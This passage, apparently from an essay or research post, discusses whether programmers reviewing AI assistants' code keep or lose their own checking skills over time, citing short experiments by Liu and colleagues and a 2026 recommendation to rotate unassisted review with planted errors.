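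Nobody in these experiments was reviewing an AI's work, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so the effect on overseers over months is uncertain. A programmer who answers "Who can get an invoice out of this function?" every week might learn to ask it unprompted. Δb would then shrink because the programmer no longer needed the assistant's question, just as evidence stopped helping practised fact-checkers. Or the programmer might come to depend on the assistant and check only what it asks about.

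Reviewing some items without help would show which of these is happening. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work, to preserve their skills and prevent fatigue. If an organisation chose the unassisted items at random and planted errors in some of them, it would also get a current baseline for estimating Δb and Δa.
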